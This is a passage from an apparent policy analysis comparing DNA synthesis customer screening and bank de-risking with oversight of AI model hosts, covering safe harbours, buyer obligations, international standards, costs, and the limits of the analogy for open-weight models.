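**Safe harbours** protect companies from liability for certain conduct. US banks have had one since 2001 for sharing information with each other about suspected money laundering. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes a similar one so that DNA suppliers could warn each other about suspicious customers, but nobody has tried it. Judging by the falling number of correspondent banks, the banks' safe harbour seems to have done little to prevent de-risking, and it was not designed to. To prevent de-risking, a safe harbour would have to protect a bank that checked a customer properly and was deceived anyway.

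Obligations on buyers are the main remedy the United States has tried for DNA synthesis. IFP credits the 2024 framework with increasing screening at home and abroad, but gives no figures. It did speak to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because customers needed to meet the conditions of US research grants. This one account shows that a duty on buyers can improve screening at a foreign company that the US government doesn't regulate, though it can't show the size of the effect.

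The reach of such a duty depends on the buyers' share of the market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US buyers make 30–40% of the world's purchases and think US rules could reduce risk in roughly half of global orders. That would require a law covering all American buyers or suppliers. The current policy covers only those with federal funding, and pharmaceutical companies, which are among the largest customers, buy much of their DNA with private money.

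**International standards** could keep suppliers from moving to lenient countries. The first global standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, appeared in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* points out that no country has to adopt it. No published figures show that it has changed how many suppliers screen. Its most likely use is as a ready-made text for governments that decide to legislate. China has no national screening policy, yet large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC, so suppliers can share a standard before their governments do.

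These remedies seem to cost little compared with a pandemic. IFP cites a British analysis which found that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year. Those figures imply an annual cost of about £60 million. The benefit depends on how likely a pandemic made from synthetic DNA is, which is very hard to estimate because one has never happened.

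### Where the comparison with model hosting holds

Fixed costs put small accounts or small suppliers at a disadvantage in all three industries. Cheaper checks would help hosts less than they help DNA suppliers, because many hosts make much smaller sales. A $1.18 check would cost nearly a quarter of a $5 purchase of model answers, although the host could spread that cost over the customer's later purchases.

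The comparison is much weaker on how easily new companies can enter the market. A new correspondent bank needs a licence, capital and other banks willing to deal with it. Making gene-length DNA takes specialised chemistry and quality control, which helps explain why only about 200 companies do it. A new host of open-weight models needs little more than a rented server and free software, so a careless host that a regulator closes could probably reopen under another name within days. IFP's 80% target makes sense when the list of suppliers changes slowly, but in hosting the remaining 20% could grow as fast as demand for it.

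A DNA supplier also has to manufacture each order, so it can refuse any of them. A company that publishes model weights loses that ability once someone downloads them. The closest equivalent in biology is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under the new US policy, such a machine must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. An ordinary GPU server has no such control, and its owner could remove one that existed only in software. Closed models are more like DNA suppliers, because every request passes through a company that can refuse it.

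Misuse is easiest to see in a DNA order, because the order specifies the exact product the customer wants. A model host also sees the whole request, but the request may not reveal its purpose. Someone asking a model to find a flaw in a program could be the program's developer or an attacker, and the host can't tell them apart by checking the request against a list of forbidden text. A refusal is also only a small setback for an attacker, who can send the same request to another host within seconds and will rarely face an investigation.

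A compute provider sees even less than a model host does and is in much the same position as a correspondent bank. If a law heavily fined compute providers for misuse by their customers' customers, the providers would have good reason to do what the banks did and stop renting to small model hosts.
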